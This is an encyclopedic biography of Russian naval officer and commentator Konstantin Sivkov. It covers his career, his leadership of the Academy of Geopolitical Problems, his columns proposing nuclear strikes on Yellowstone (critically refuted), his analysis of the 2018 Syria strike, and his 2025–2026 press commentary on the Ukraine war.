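# Konstantin Sivkov: naval officer, General Staff researcher and military columnist

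## From the Soviet Navy to the Academy of Geopolitical Problems, 1976–2015

Konstantin Valentinovich Sivkov is a retired Russian naval officer and doctor of military sciences who serves as deputy president for information policy of the Russian Academy of Missile and Artillery Sciences (RARAN) and comments on military affairs in the Russian press. Lenta.ru's *Доктор военных наук рассказал о заслуге России в борьбе с Западом* (2026) used that title for him in September 2026, and AiF's *Военный эксперт Сивков заявил о высокой эффективности российской ПВО* (2026) described him only as a "military expert" five weeks later. Before he became a commentator, he spent about three decades in military institutions, including nine years in the fleet and most of the rest in study, teaching and research. He then helped lead the Academy of Geopolitical Problems, a Moscow organisation of analysts, and was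 its president until March 2015.

Most biographical notes on Sivkov repeat the same short text, which he probably supplied himself, as contributors to journals and news sites usually do. Two versions are BRIQ's *Konstantin Sivkov*, an author biography in a Turkish quarterly on China's Belt and Road Initiative, and *Sivkov Konstantin Valentinovich*, an entry in an online database on information warfare, which credits the Russian news site Svobodnaya Pressa. They agree on nearly every date and list the same schools and posts in the same order, but this is weak confirmation because both seem to derive from one original. Their differences often come from translation.

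### Naval service and military schooling

Sivkov comes from Krasnodar in southern Russia, according to OpenSanctions, a database of sanctions lists and similar records. In 1976 he graduated from the A. S. Popov Higher Naval School of Radio Electronics, which trained officers for the navy's radio, radar and other electronic equipment. Its graduates joined the fleet as technical specialists, while navigators and gunnery officers could expect to work towards command of a ship.

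From 1976 to 1985 he served in the Soviet Navy. Neither note names a ship, a fleet or a post, so it is unclear whether he served at sea or at a shore station, or whether he ever commanded anything larger than a technical department. These nine years are the only part of his career spent with operating forces, which matters because he later wrote a good deal about war.

Sivkov probably left the fleet in 1985 to study at the Naval Academy in Leningrad, and he was almost certainly not discharged that year. The academy prepared serving mid-career officers for senior command and staff posts. He graduated from its command faculty in 1987 and stayed on as a lecturer.

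BRIQ places Sivkov's teaching in the "A.A. Grechko Department of Naval Management", but in the 1980s the whole academy was named after Andrei Grechko, a Soviet marshal and defence minister. IO RAS's *Anatoliy Rodionov*, a page on a hydrophysicist at the Institute of Oceanology of the Russian Academy of Sciences, records that he completed his higher military education at the "Grechko Naval Academy" in 1989. OpenSanctions lists the same academy under its later name, the N. G. Kuznetsov Naval Academy. "Management" is also misleading, because the Russian word *upravlenie* also means control. The department taught how a commander directs ships, aircraft and submarines, a subject the information-warfare database renders as "Management of Navy Forces". An electronics officer would have been a natural choice to teach it, since that kind of control depends on communications and sensors.

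In 1992 Sivkov completed the main course of the Military Academy of the General Staff, the highest military school in the Soviet Union and then in Russia. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, while he was studying there. The academy teaches officers from all the services to think about whole theatres of war, whereas the Naval Academy deals with fleets. Many of its graduates go on to high command. Sivkov stayed on for a doctorate and, according to BRIQ, was invited to do so.

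Russian sources usually give his rank as captain first rank, which is directly below rear admiral in the Soviet and Russian navies and equal to an army colonel. BRIQ heads its biography of him "Retired Admiral Dr.", but the text lists no fleet command, senior staff post or promotion to flag rank, and an officer who had reached flag rank would be unlikely to leave it out. Captain first rank also fits the career of a lecturer and researcher with a higher degree. The "admiral" is most likely an editor's mistake.

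Another Soviet officer attended similar schools but, unlike Sivkov, became an admiral. According to a career summary kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), this submariner held commands at various levels in the Black Sea Fleet from 1968 to 1976, graduated from a naval academy in 1978, and returned to the fleet in posts from chief of staff to commander of a submarine division. After finishing the General Staff Academy in 1990, he became first deputy chief of staff of the Black Sea Fleet, then first deputy commander of the Baltic Fleet, and in 1993 a vice admiral. He returned to a larger command after each period of study, whereas Sivkov went on to teach and then to study further, so similar diplomas give little indication of what an officer has commanded.

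### The doctorate and the General Staff's research centre

Russia has two research degrees. The candidate of sciences is roughly equivalent to a Western PhD. The higher degree, doctor of sciences, usually requires a second, larger dissertation, and many Russian academics never earn it. A doctor of military sciences holds the higher degree in the theory of war, a field that ranges from strategy and the conduct of operations to the organisation of forces. The degree certifies research and doesn't give its holder authority over troops or show that they have led them.

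The information-warfare database dates Sivkov's dissertation defence to 1996. According to BRIQ, he completed his doctoral studies before joining the Centre for Military-Strategic Research in 1995. Both accounts can be correct if he finished the doctoral programme in 1995, three years after the main course, and defended the dissertation a year later while working at the Centre. Such a gap is common in Russia. Neither note gives the dissertation's title or subject, which makes his expertise harder to judge, because "military sciences" could cover anything from the control of a naval task force to nuclear strategy.

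He worked at the Centre, the General Staff's research institute, from 1995 to 2007, longer than he spent in any other post before he turned to journalism. The General Staff plans and directs the operations of Russia's armed forces. The Centre's researchers study what kinds of war Russia may have to fight, which threats deserve the most attention, and what size and mix of forces the country needs. Their superiors may use, alter or set aside their studies and recommendations, and outsiders can seldom tell which.

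Another part of the General Staff, the Main Operations Directorate, does the planning. General Yuri Baluyevsky, who headed the General Staff from 2004 to 2008, rose through the directorate, according to a career summary published by PIR Center, a Moscow arms control institute. He came from the ground forces and held leading posts in the directorate from 1982 to 1988. He returned in 1990, left to serve as chief of staff and first deputy commander of the Russian forces in the Caucasus from 1993 to 1995, and came back in June 1995 as a deputy to the directorate's chief. Sivkov also worked at the General Staff after joining the Centre that year, but his job was to study war rather than prepare operations as Baluyevsky did.

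Twelve years at the Centre would have given Sivkov practice in comparing forces and building scenarios, and probably access to classified material. His time there is not evidence that he drafted a war plan or that any chief of the General Staff acted on his advice. Any classified knowledge he had would have become increasingly outdated from 2007.

Sivkov most likely left military service in 2007, though the date is uncertain. The database lists him as "serving" at the Centre until that year, which suggests that he was still an officer. However, Russian military institutes also employ retired officers as civilians, and the biographies treat his time there as a single period. According to the same database, in 2007 he worked at a research centre of the Moscow City University of Management, which trains the city's civil servants.

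### Ivashov and the Academy of Geopolitical Problems

The database also lists Sivkov as researching "geopolitical problems and Russia's place in them" from 1999, while he was still at the Centre. The Academy of Geopolitical Problems was founded in or around the same year, judging by an item on its tenth anniversary in the St Petersburg journal *Geopolitics and Security* early in 2010. Sivkov may have been there from the start, but the matching dates are the only evidence for this, and the names of the founders are not established.

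The academy's best-known leader was Leonid Ivashov, a retired colonel general, the Russian rank above lieutenant general. He was a senior aide to the Soviet defence minister Dmitry Ustinov from 1976 to 1984, and from 1996 to 2001 he ran the Russian Defence Ministry's department for military cooperation with other countries. In 1999 he helped organise the Russian paratroopers' dash to reach Pristina airport in Kosovo before NATO's troops. He retired in 2001 and took over as the academy's president in 2004. Ivashov had a long career close to ministers and their decisions, which Sivkov's record lacks, and his reputation gave the academy much of its standing.

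In Russia, an "academy" can be a state institution with a budget and elected members, such as the Russian Academy of Sciences; a military college; or an association that experts have set up themselves and that awards its own titles. The Academy of Geopolitical Problems appears to be an association of this last kind. It had "academicians" and "corresponding members", in imitation of the Academy of Sciences, and the journal's list of editors uses initials to distinguish the two bodies. Neither that list nor the journal's imprint gives it a role in government. Someone described in a press report as an officer of the academy is therefore a member of a circle of analysts, many of them professors or retired officers, and not a representative of the Russian state.

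The last 2010 issue of the journal *Geopolitics and Security* gives the fullest picture of that circle. The journal's founders were a private company, a publishing house and Voenmeh, a state technical university in St Petersburg that trains weapons engineers. The academy helped publish the journal and reported its own events there, and one of the academy's vice-presidents, the philosopher Igor Kefeli, was editor-in-chief. The journal, but not the academy, gained official recognition in February 2010, when the Higher Attestation Commission, the state body that oversees research degrees, added it to the list of periodicals in which degree candidates must publish their main results.

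The articles in that issue show what the academy's members and their associates meant by geopolitics. E. S. Belukova's piece on the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation starts from the British geographer Halford Mackinder's 1904 argument that the key to world power lay in the Eurasian "heartland", then largely part of the Russian Empire. M. V. Kybalny reviews the US Navy's programme Sea Power 21 and finds in it the reasoning that control of the oceans brings control of trade, then wealth, then dominance in space, and finally control of events on Earth. Askar Akaev, president of Kyrgyzstan until protesters drove him out in March 2005, argues that the "colour revolutions" in Georgia, Ukraine and his own country followed a script meant to pull them away from Russia. Akaev writes as a witness, but he also had an obvious interest in blaming his fall on Washington. All three writers take rivalry between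 great powers over territory as the basic fact of politics, and Kybalny and Akaev present the United States as the power on the offensive.

The same issue lists Sivkov as first vice-president of the academy, with Ivashov as president. This is the firmest date for his vice-presidency. He held the post by late 2010 but may have taken it up some years earlier. He was also one of 21 members of the editorial board. The issue's index of everything the journal published in 2009 and 2010 lists five articles by Ivashov, two by another vice-president, K. N. Sokolov, and none by Sivkov. He may well have published elsewhere in those years, but this was the scholarly journal closest to the academy.

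In 2012 he began writing a column for the defence weekly *Voenno-promyshlennyi kurier*, and soon afterwards he succeeded Ivashov as president. The biographical notes date his presidency from 2013 to 2015, and BRIQ gives March as the month it ended. Accounts of Ivashov's career put the end of his first term in 2014 and describe a break of about a year before his return. A handover in the winter of 2013–14 would roughly reconcile these dates. There is no dispute about when Sivkov's term ended, as the academy re-elected Ivashov in the last days of March 2015.

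The return seems to have followed a vote against the man in office. The Russian news site Ruskline reported it on 30 March 2015, and the link to its story contains a sentence in transliterated Russian that means "the meeting considered his work unsatisfactory". "His" can hardly refer to Ivashov, whom the members had just chosen, so it very probably refers to Sivkov. The wording doesn't show whether the complaint concerned money, politics, neglect of the office or personal rivalry.

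Sivkov did not return as Ivashov's deputy. *Geopolitics and Security* (2016), a double issue from the end of that year, lists Kefeli as first vice-president and Ivashov as chair of a new editorial council. Of the 21 board members of 2010, 18 still had a seat on the council or on a smaller editorial board. Sivkov and Sokolov, the academy's two Moscow vice-presidents in 2010, were among the three who did not. Their absence could reflect a quarrel inside the Moscow leadership, or only the journal's closer ties to St Petersburg, where two state universities were by then its sole founders.

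Ivashov was still president at the end of 2017, when *Geopolitics and Security* (2017) also listed him as a professor at Moscow State Linguistic University. His and Sivkov's public positions later diverged much further. In January 2022 Ivashov called on Vladimir Putin to resign over the threatened invasion of Ukraine. By 2026 Sivkov had become an official of RARAN, and Russian newspapers quoted him in support of the war.

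## Columns in Voenno-promyshlennyi kurier from 2012

Sivkov began his column in *Voenno-promyshlennyi kurier* (VPK, "Military-Industrial Courier") in 2012. Western reports usually call the paper VPK News, after its website. Its masthead describes it as an all-Russian weekly published since 19 August 2003 and names an "Association of Military-Industrial Companies". By the last week of April 2018 it had reached issue 729.

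The paper appears to have belonged to Igor Ashurbeyli, a businessman who once ran the Moscow design bureau behind Russia's long-range air-defence missiles. A copy of issue 729 is on the website of his holding company, Socium. That issue promotes a new issue of the magazine *Aerospace Sphere* with a long quotation from Ashurbeyli about Asgardia, the "space state" he founded. It is unclear what happened to the paper after 2022.

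Its readers were probably people in or near the defence industry. Issue 729 has pages on state defence orders and on factories moving to civilian goods, and a Moscow maker of piezoelectric parts advertises in it. The general public took less notice of the paper, which had fewer than 2,000 followers on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, in the spring of 2015. A poll of visitors to its website about the resignation of Armenia's prime minister under pressure from protesters gives some idea of their politics. In it, 40 per cent called the resignation the standard start of a "colour revolution", 41 per cent said there would have been no unrest if Armenia had held on to Russia, and only 7 per cent saw a normal democratic process.

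Alongside Sivkov, VPK published academics, think-tank analysts and serving commanders. In the same issue Alexander Lapin, then commander of Russia's Central Military District, wrote about the Syrian campaign, in which he had been chief of staff of the Russian force. Alexander Khramchikhin of the Institute of Political and Military Analysis surveyed Mexico's armed forces, and two professors, one of them from the Defence Ministry's Military University, accused the American press of waging psychological warfare on its own readers. A week earlier the paper had run a piece under the name of Colonel General Sergei Rudskoy, the head of the General Staff's Main Operations Directorate. VPK was therefore close to the military establishment, but a column in it had only the authority of its author.

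### Yellowstone and the asymmetric response

Sivkov's best-known column appeared in late March 2015, most likely on the 25th, in the last days of his presidency of the Academy of Geopolitical Problems. In it he proposed that Russia build a small number of extremely powerful nuclear weapons and aim them at places where he thought an explosion would set off a natural catastrophe in the United States. A long machine-translated extract survives on a blog, below a copy of the press report *Russian analyst urges nuclear attack on Yellowstone National Park and San Andreas* (2015).

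Sivkov first argues that Russia is in a worse position than the Soviet Union was half a century earlier, because its economy is smaller, it has lost the communist idea that held society together, and it has no alliance like the Warsaw Pact. He concludes that Russia can't match NATO's forces and so needs an "asymmetric" weapon, one of a different and cheaper kind.

Sivkov's preference for an asymmetric response was ordinary in Russian strategic thinking, though the solution he chose set him apart. In the 1980s Soviet scientists had recommended cheap countermeasures to Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme rather than copying it. Blank (2016) observes in *Russia and the Next RMA* that Russian leaders have long openly advocated an asymmetric or indirect strategy, and quotes Vladimir Putin telling parliament in 2014 that Russia would stay out of a costly arms race and rely on "innovative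 solutions".

His case for it is geographical. Most Russians live far from the oceans, and much of Siberia rests on thick layers of basalt, which he expects to withstand even very large explosions. In the United States, by his figures, more than 80 per cent of the population lives on low-lying coasts, and he cites the flooding of New Orleans in 2005 as an example of the damage water can do there. The American weak points he names include the San Andreas fault in California, some 1,300 kilometres long, and the Yellowstone supervolcano, which he says erupts about every 600,000 years and last erupted about that long ago. He also names undersea faults off both American coasts, where he thinks explosions could raise giant tsunamis, an idea he credits to the physicist Andrei Sakharov. He says about a dozen weapons would be enough and Russia could have them within ten years.

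At the end of the extract, Sivkov presents the weapons as a deterrent. He concedes that an eruption would be a disaster for all of civilisation and that the waves would also sweep over Europe. He concludes that the mere possibility of using such a weapon "should stop all thought of aggression against Russia", and that its appearance would remove the threat of a large-scale war even if the enemy had complete superiority in conventional arms.

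Little of that argument reached Western readers. Most of them saw the *Sydney Morning Herald*'s report, which opened by saying that Sivkov had described "the best way to attack the United States". OODA Loop, an American security news site, carried its headline and opening lines. The Ukrainian site Censor.NET ran *Russian analyst urges nuclear attack on the United States*, citing the American conspiracy site Infowars, and the chain of sources led back to the *Herald*'s translation. Business Insider's *A Russian 'Doctor of Military Sciences' says Moscow should just nuke Yellowstone* did add a condition in its headline, "if tensions boil over". DeMaria, in *Russian geologist thinks Vladimir Putin can trigger a super volcano in America*, called Sivkov a geologist, which he had never been, and wrote that he "wants Russia to attack the U.S." One British-style tabloid report, reposted as *Russians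 Have A Truly Apocalyptic Vision Of The Future (Rev 16)* (2015), came closer to his argument, because its first bullet point was that Russia needed a new "asymmetric" weapon.

It is therefore wrong to say that Sivkov urged an attack, since by his own estimate the weapons would take years to build. But he did much to invite that misreading. He writes much more about destruction than deterrence, and one of the column's subheadings promises an apocalypse "simply and inexpensively". A few months earlier he had told the news site Pravda.ru that the American elite would answer for its crimes only if its armed forces were destroyed.

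He returned to the idea in VPK in October 2018, just after Donald Trump said that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles. The claim that Sivkov wanted to bring Washington back to arms talks comes from this second article. According to RT's *US would be history if Russia nukes Yellowstone volcano with mega-bombs* (2018), he argued that Russia needed the ability to destroy the United States at a stroke in order to persuade it to end the arms race, return to negotiations and give up sanctions. This would make large-scale nuclear war "irrational" again, he argued. The number of weapons he proposed rose from a dozen in 2015 to 40 or 50, so that a few would get through however a war went. RT, a Russian state broadcaster, still called him president of the academy more than three years after he left the post. Its headline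 was at least as alarmist as the Western ones of 2015, as was that of *EXPERT* (2018), a reposted summary which referred to "the nuclear way to destroy the U.S.A."

The proposal has a weakness even as a plan for deterrence. In 2015 Russia already had more than 1,500 strategic warheads deployed, enough to destroy the United States without triggering a geological disaster. A dozen more would add something only if the existing force might fail, because an American first strike could disarm it or missile defences could stop what was left. The word "again" in the 2018 article suggests that Sivkov believed something like this. In a smaller, conventional war, the threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would be catastrophic for everyone, including Russia.

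The geology is weaker still. In November 2018 the US Geological Survey responded to "tabloid headlines" about such schemes, without naming Sivkov, in *Can nuclear blast trigger Yellowstone eruption* (2018). It said the plan had "zero chance of working", because a powerful natural shock had already failed to cause an eruption. In 1959 an earthquake of magnitude 7.3 struck at Hebgen Lake, on the western edge of the park. It released more energy than a two-megaton bomb, and because it struck about ten kilometres down, beside the magma body, most of that energy went straight into the rock. A bomb exploded above ground would lose most of its energy to the air. Some hot springs and geysers changed their behaviour after the earthquake, but the volcano did not erupt. From traces of older earthquakes on the same fault, the survey estimates that there may have been a dozen such shocks since Yellowstone's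 last lava flow 70,000 years ago, and hundreds since its last giant eruption 631,000 years ago.

This refutes Sivkov's statement that a "relatively small" push from a megaton-class weapon would be enough. It is weaker evidence against the far larger weapons he actually wanted, which would release many times the energy of the Hebgen Lake earthquake. The better objection to those is that an eruption needs a large body of liquid rock under enough pressure to rise. USGS puts the liquid share of Yellowstone's magma store at only 5 to 15 per cent, and a bigger bomb would not melt the crystal that makes up the rest.

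Yellowstone is also not due for a giant eruption. It has had three in 2.1 million years, and the two intervals between them average about 735,000 years, so even if eruptions came at regular intervals, the next would be roughly 100,000 years away. The Russian volcanologist I. V. Melekestsev (2019), of the Institute of Volcanology and Seismology in Kamchatka, re-examined the reconstructions of Yellowstone's past and concluded that no super-eruption would happen for at least hundreds to thousands of years, partly because the system has been weakening for two million years. He was writing about natural eruptions, but a weakening volcano is also a poor candidate for triggering one deliberately.

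The two sides of the San Andreas fault slide past each other horizontally and mostly on land, whereas a large tsunami usually requires the seabed to rise or drop.

### The April 2018 strike on Syria

On the night of 13–14 April 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three sites in Syria that they linked to chemical weapons. Ten days later, Sivkov's analysis started on the front page of VPK News under a title that means roughly "Global Strike: Slowly and Sadly". The title plays on Prompt Global Strike, an American plan to hit distant targets quickly with non-nuclear weapons. This column is closer to his professional training than the one on Yellowstone, and its whole text survives, so readers can follow his reasoning.

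He begins with the attacking force. At sea he lists the American cruiser *Monterey* and the destroyer *Laboon*. In the air he lists B-1B bombers carrying GBU-38 guided bombs, F-15 and F-16 fighters with missiles that were "possibly" AGM-158s, and four British Tornados with Storm Shadow cruise missiles. He writes that the French supposedly took part too, but that nobody noticed.

He works out the number of weapons from this list. Sources gave totals between 103 and 110, which he reconciles by supposing that the allies launched 110 and seven broke down. The two ships could have fired 50 to 60 Tomahawk cruise missiles and the British fired eight, which he says leaves 52 to 62 bombs and missiles from American aircraft. Subtracting correctly from 110 leaves 42 to 52.

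Sivkov takes the results from the Russian Defence Ministry's announcement that Syrian air defences had shot down 71 of the 103 missiles that entered the country's airspace, or 69 per cent. Because the damage seemed slight and only three people were reported hurt, he supposes that most of the remaining 32 missed, and estimates that 10 to 15 reached their targets.

Lieutenant General Kenneth McKenzie of the Joint Staff gave a different account at the Pentagon on 14 April. He said that the allies had fired 105 weapons, all of which reached their targets, and that Syria had launched about 40 interceptors, most of them after the last missile had landed.

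| | Russian Defence Ministry | Sivkov | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons fired | 103 | 110, of which 7 failed | 105 |
| Shot down | 71 | 71 | 0 |
| Reached their targets | at most 32 | 10–15 | 105 |

Sivkov also got much of the force wrong, according to the Pentagon's list. *Monterey* and *Laboon* fired 37 Tomahawks between them, and a second destroyer and a submarine that he didn't mention fired another 29. The B-1Bs launched 19 AGM-158 missiles and dropped no GBU-38 bombs. France fired 12 missiles, more than Britain did. Sivkov was writing within days of the event, but McKenzie had given out these numbers on the first morning, and Sivkov neither used them nor explained why they should be rejected.

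Sivkov spends most of the column trying to explain a success that he admits almost no one had expected. In earlier wars, he says, defences of this type had stopped no more than 20 per cent of a Tomahawk salvo. He gives several reasons Syria might have done better. The attack lasted about an hour and a half, so the missiles arrived singly or in groups of up to six, with gaps longer than the 30 to 40 seconds a battery needs between shots. Russian advisers had trained the Syrian crews, although he grants that Yugoslavia's crews in 1999 were also professionals and did much worse. He also thinks the attackers did not jam the Syrian radars.

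His evidence for this last point is the 69 per cent itself, which matches what such batteries achieve on a test range against missiles unprotected by jamming. The argument is circular, because he uses the ministry's figure to show that there was no jamming and then uses the absence of jamming to explain the figure. Both steps fail if the 71 interceptions didn't happen.

The most instructive passage concerns warning time. A ground radar can see a cruise missile flying at 50 metres only when it is 25 to 30 kilometres away, because the curve of the earth hides it until then. That leaves the defenders two to five minutes, and a command system without automation needs two to four minutes just to assign the target to a battery. A Russian A-50 radar aircraft could spot the same missile from above at 200 to 250 kilometres, giving 14 to 18 minutes' warning. These figures are correct for a missile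 flying a little below the speed of sound, and they explain well why old air defences failed in Iraq and Libya. It is less clear whether they explain anything about Syria. An A-50 had been seen in the country, but Sivkov himself says that open sources contain no information that it helped that night.

He also suggests that Russian or Syrian jamming of satellite navigation sent many of the surviving missiles astray. As evidence, he cites the American strike on the Shayrat air base in April 2017, where he says more than half the missiles missed. The Russian government also said this, but American officials said 58 of the 59 hit.

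His conclusions go well beyond the evidence. He calls the strike a "crushing defeat" for the United States, questions the whole idea of Prompt Global Strike, and announces a "tectonic shift in military science". He estimates the cost at nearly half a billion dollars, or about 4.5 million per weapon, although he believes many of the weapons were GBU-38 bombs, whose guidance kits he prices at 35,000 dollars each. He expects foreign buyers to take more interest in Russian air defences, because politicians will remember only that "old Russian" systems beat the newest American missiles. Yet the Russian ministry, in a breakdown published two days after the strike, credited 23 of the 71 interceptions to the Pantsir, a modern system missing from Sivkov's list of what Syria used.

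Sivkov's underlying idea is sound. Subsonic missiles that arrive a few at a time, without jamming to protect them, are vulnerable even to old defences if the crews have enough warning. But he needed a clear example of this, and the one he chose relied on the word of a government that had every reason to claim it had happened.

### Military robots

In the years after these columns, Russian strategists began to describe robots as another asymmetric response. Marcinek and Han (2023), in *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, a study for the American research institute RAND, found what looked like a growing consensus in Russia that robotics and artificial intelligence could provide a cheap but capable force, with machines replacing soldiers instead of merely assisting them. It is not established, even at second hand, what Sivkov expects robots to do, how much he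 would leave to people, or whether he considers robots a threat to Russia or an opportunity. In the columns above, he comes closest to the subject in the passage on warning time, where the minutes lost in a command system without automation determine whether a battery can fire at all. He argues there for faster control of weapons but does not say whether a person or a machine should decide to fire.

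## Missile academy official and media commentator, 2015–2026

By April 2018 Sivkov was deputy president for information policy of RARAN, and he still held the title in September 2026. It is unclear when he joined. RARAN is a state body, unlike the association of analysts he had led until 2015. Boris Yeltsin created it by decree in 1994 to revive the Soviet Academy of Artillery Sciences, which existed from 1946 to 1953. Its members are mostly weapons designers, military scientists and officers, and it works on arms development. Vasily Burenok, a major general who had run the Defence Ministry's institute for planning weapons programmes, became its president in the 2010s.

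Sivkov's Russian title at the academy, *zamestitel prezidenta po informatsionnoi politike*, means a deputy to the president with one area of work, probably publicity and press relations, though RARAN's internal division of duties is unclear. BRIQ calls him the academy's vice-president, and the Chinese service of Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, uses a word that can mean the same. These titles make him sound like the second-in-command. OpenSanctions also lists him as a full member of the academy, the higher of the two usual grades in Russian academies. Neither position makes his remarks official. The outlets that quote him present his remarks as his own opinion, and he also comments on subjects unrelated to artillery, such as German elections.

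### Television, radio and the news sites

The information-warfare database entry *Sivkov Konstantin Valentinovich* describes him as a regular guest on Russian television's political talk shows. He has also been a columnist for Tsargrad, according to OpenSanctions. Tsargrad is the television and news company of Konstantin Malofeev, an Orthodox monarchist businessman whom the European Union and the United States sanctioned in 2014 over the conflict in Ukraine.

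Sivkov made many of his 2026 remarks to *Komsomolskaya Pravda*, a mass-market daily with its own radio station and news site, and other sites then turned single remarks into news items. In October 2026 he told the paper's radio station that Russian air defence was 99.9 per cent effective and far better than the American kind. Lenta.ru published a story at 6.46 on the morning of 16 October, followed by AiF at 8.37, Sputnik's Chinese service about ten minutes later, and Vesti.ru, the state broadcaster's news site, at 11.18. Life.ru, which declares financial support from Russia's digital development ministry, published *«Эффективность — 99,9%»* (2026) the next morning.

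All five headlines rest on one man's comments on one radio programme, so they do not show wide agreement. Sputnik's item repeats Lenta.ru's closing paragraph about a different expert, so it was probably a translation. Neither outlet compared the remark with reports from the places the drones had attacked. Lenta.ru and Life.ru put "doctor of military sciences" in their headlines, which gives an on-air comment some of the authority of research.

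Life.ru also reported from the broadcast that Sivkov expects Rassvet, a Russian satellite communications system meant to rival Starlink, to help the armed forces exchange data faster and react sooner to targets. This is consistent with his 2018 column on Syria and more useful than the percentage in the headline.

### Ivashov's appeal and the forecasts of early 2022

Leonid Ivashov, Sivkov's former superior at the Academy of Geopolitical Problems, publicly opposed the war three and a half weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. He issued an appeal on 31 January 2022 as chairman of the All-Russian Officers Assembly, which the political scientist Peter Rutland, writing for the scholarly network PONARS Eurasia, calls a small radical nationalist veterans' organisation. The communist-leaning newspaper Sovetskaya Rossiya (2022) printed the appeal on its front page the next day.

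In the appeal, Ivashov argues that Russia is threatened by a falling population, incompetent leaders and a passive society. He acknowledges threats from abroad but calls them "not critical at the moment", because nuclear weapons are under reliable control and NATO is not massing forces. He says Ukraine, as an independent state and a member of the United Nations, has the right to defend itself. He concludes that the crisis is artificial and that Russia's leaders want a war to keep their power and the wealth they have stolen. He demands that Vladimir Putin drop the "criminal policy of provoking a war" and resign.

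Rutland notes that Ivashov had supported the annexation of Crimea and wanted Putin to go further and carve a pro-Russian territory out of southern and eastern Ukraine. The appeal nonetheless says that Moscow's foreign policy had failed, citing as proof the world's refusal to recognise Crimea as Russian. The military commentator Aleksandr Golts at first thought the appeal was fake.

It is hard to say how many officers agreed. *Colonel-General Leonid Ivashov*, published by the Belarusian opposition site Charter 97, gives Ivashov's own figure of 76 per cent support among the retired officers his organisation had asked. People who answer a survey from a veterans' group are likely to share its outlook, so the figure is weak evidence of opinion in the officer corps. Just Security's *Retired Russian Generals Criticize Putin Over Ukraine, Renew Call for His Resignation* reported that some others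 agreed with Ivashov.

His forecasts have a mixed record. He expected thousands or tens of thousands of deaths, the most severe sanctions and lasting hatred between Russians and Ukrainians. The sanctions and the hatred followed, and the deaths exceeded his estimate. By 2025, journalists at Mediazona and the BBC had confirmed the names of more than 100,000 Russian soldiers killed. But he also wrote that NATO's members would be obliged to declare war on Russia, and that Turkey might send two field armies and its fleet to take Crimea. Instead, NATO armed Ukraine but stayed out of the fighting, and Turkey offered to mediate.

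Mikhail Khodarenok, a retired colonel, made a better forecast. According to Rutland, he edited VPK from 2010 to 2015, so he was the editor when Sivkov began his column there and when the Yellowstone article appeared. On 3 February 2022 Khodarenok attacked the idea that one great missile strike would make Ukraine collapse. He wrote that Russians underestimated how much Ukrainians hated them, that nobody would meet the army with bread, salt and flowers, and that Ukraine's cities would produce "more than one Stalingrad or Grozny". The failure to take Kyiv that spring and the destruction of Mariupol proved him right within four months.

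Sivkov's predictions from those weeks are not established, so they cannot be compared with theirs. No reply from him to Ivashov is known, though he could well have given one on television, where a guest's remarks are often not written down. His later statements show that they disagreed. Ivashov held that the danger to Russia came from its own government and that the West posed no urgent threat, whereas in September 2026 Sivkov described the whole war as a campaign to defeat the West.

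### Escalation and the West, August and September 2026

On 5 August 2026 the news site RuNews24 reported Sivkov as saying that Russia had begun to strike Ukraine harder because the risk of a direct clash with NATO had fallen. Two or three months earlier, he said, people had openly discussed sending European contingents to Ukraine, which would in effect have meant a European war against Russia. The site's headline also mentions nuclear escalation, so he may have meant that fear of Russia's nuclear weapons had made the Europeans reconsider, which would reflect the same faith in deterrence as his Yellowstone column.

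Sivkov cited the change in public discussion as evidence. Britain and France had indeed been promoting a European force since 2025, but they proposed to send it after a ceasefire, a condition his description leaves out. Moscow had said it would treat such troops as targets, so his fear of a wider war had some basis even if the force arrived after a ceasefire.

The link he draws to Russian strikes is weaker. In one night in September 2025, while the European plan was still under consideration, Russia sent more than 800 drones and decoys against Ukraine, a record at the time. Fear of NATO had evidently not held it back much. Russian commanders may have avoided particular targets for that reason, but Sivkov would need to name those targets, or a decision to spare them, to support his claim.

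A month later he told *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that the "united West" was no longer united and that Russia deserved part of the credit. He cited three signs, Lenta.ru reported on 10 September: the electoral success of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party that opposes arming Ukraine; the quarrel between Europe and the United States; and American conflicts "even with England". In mentioning the AfD, he was probably thinking of the state election in Saxony-Anhalt four days earlier.

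The divisions were real, and Donald Trump's disputes with European governments over tariffs, Greenland and military spending were public and bitter. Crediting Russia with them is harder to justify. Each quarrel had its own causes in Washington or in European politics, and German voters had turned to the AfD largely over immigration and the economy. The war added to the strain through energy prices and arguments about aid. Sivkov's cautious claim that the divisions had causes "including" Russia's actions is therefore defensible, but it is so loose that almost any Western dispute would confirm it.

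He then said that London and Washington were fighting each other, and that the Americans needed Moscow's help to crush a "British grouping" on the battlefield in Ukraine. He offered no evidence. Britain has trained and armed Ukrainian troops, but the army facing Russia is Ukraine's, under Ukrainian command. Sivkov also said that everything at the front served "the defeat of the West, not Ukraine". Casting the West as the real enemy makes four and a half years of war against a much smaller neighbour look less like a failure.

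Lenta.ru set this beside Putin's remark in June that Western countries had tried and failed to defeat Russia. Sivkov went further than the official line by saying that Russia was beating the West.

### Air defence, October 2026

The claim about air defence is easier to test because Sivkov gave figures for one night, 13–14 October. According to Lenta.ru, he said that Ukraine launched 902 drones and that one got through, in the Saratov region. Vesti.ru quotes him as saying that Russia destroyed 902 and that one more reached a data centre there. Both versions give an interception rate of 99.9 per cent. For comparison, he said that half the drones had reached their targets in the spring, when American forces were defending against 500 Iranian drones a day.

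Vesti.ru's wording is probably right, since the regional site Versia-Saratov attributes the count of more than 900 drones shot down to Russia's Defence Ministry, which was reporting its own side's success. The ministry can count the drones it believes it shot down, but the percentage also depends on how many Ukraine launched, which that count does not show.

The other figure, a single drone getting through, is hard to reconcile with reports from the ground. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia's largest Sberbank data center* (2026) reports that Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, confirmed an attack on the data centre it was building in Balakovo, a city on the Volga. Photographs suggested that the strike had also damaged a hangar about 200 metres away. The regional governor reported one death and damage to several residential buildings, and houses lost power after an explosion near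 an electricity grid facility. Radio Svoboda, the Russian service of the American-funded RFE/RL, also named the city's steelworks among the targets.

Balakovo was not the only place affected. Deputy prime minister Alexander Novak said that refineries in the Saratov and Ryazan regions had come under attack on 14 October, according to the regional news site Yuzhny Federalny. Ryazan is more than 500 kilometres from the data centre. Novak's statement does not establish how badly the attack damaged either plant, and falling debris from intercepted drones could account for some of the destruction in Balakovo. Even so, one drone is unlikely to explain all the reported attacks and damage.

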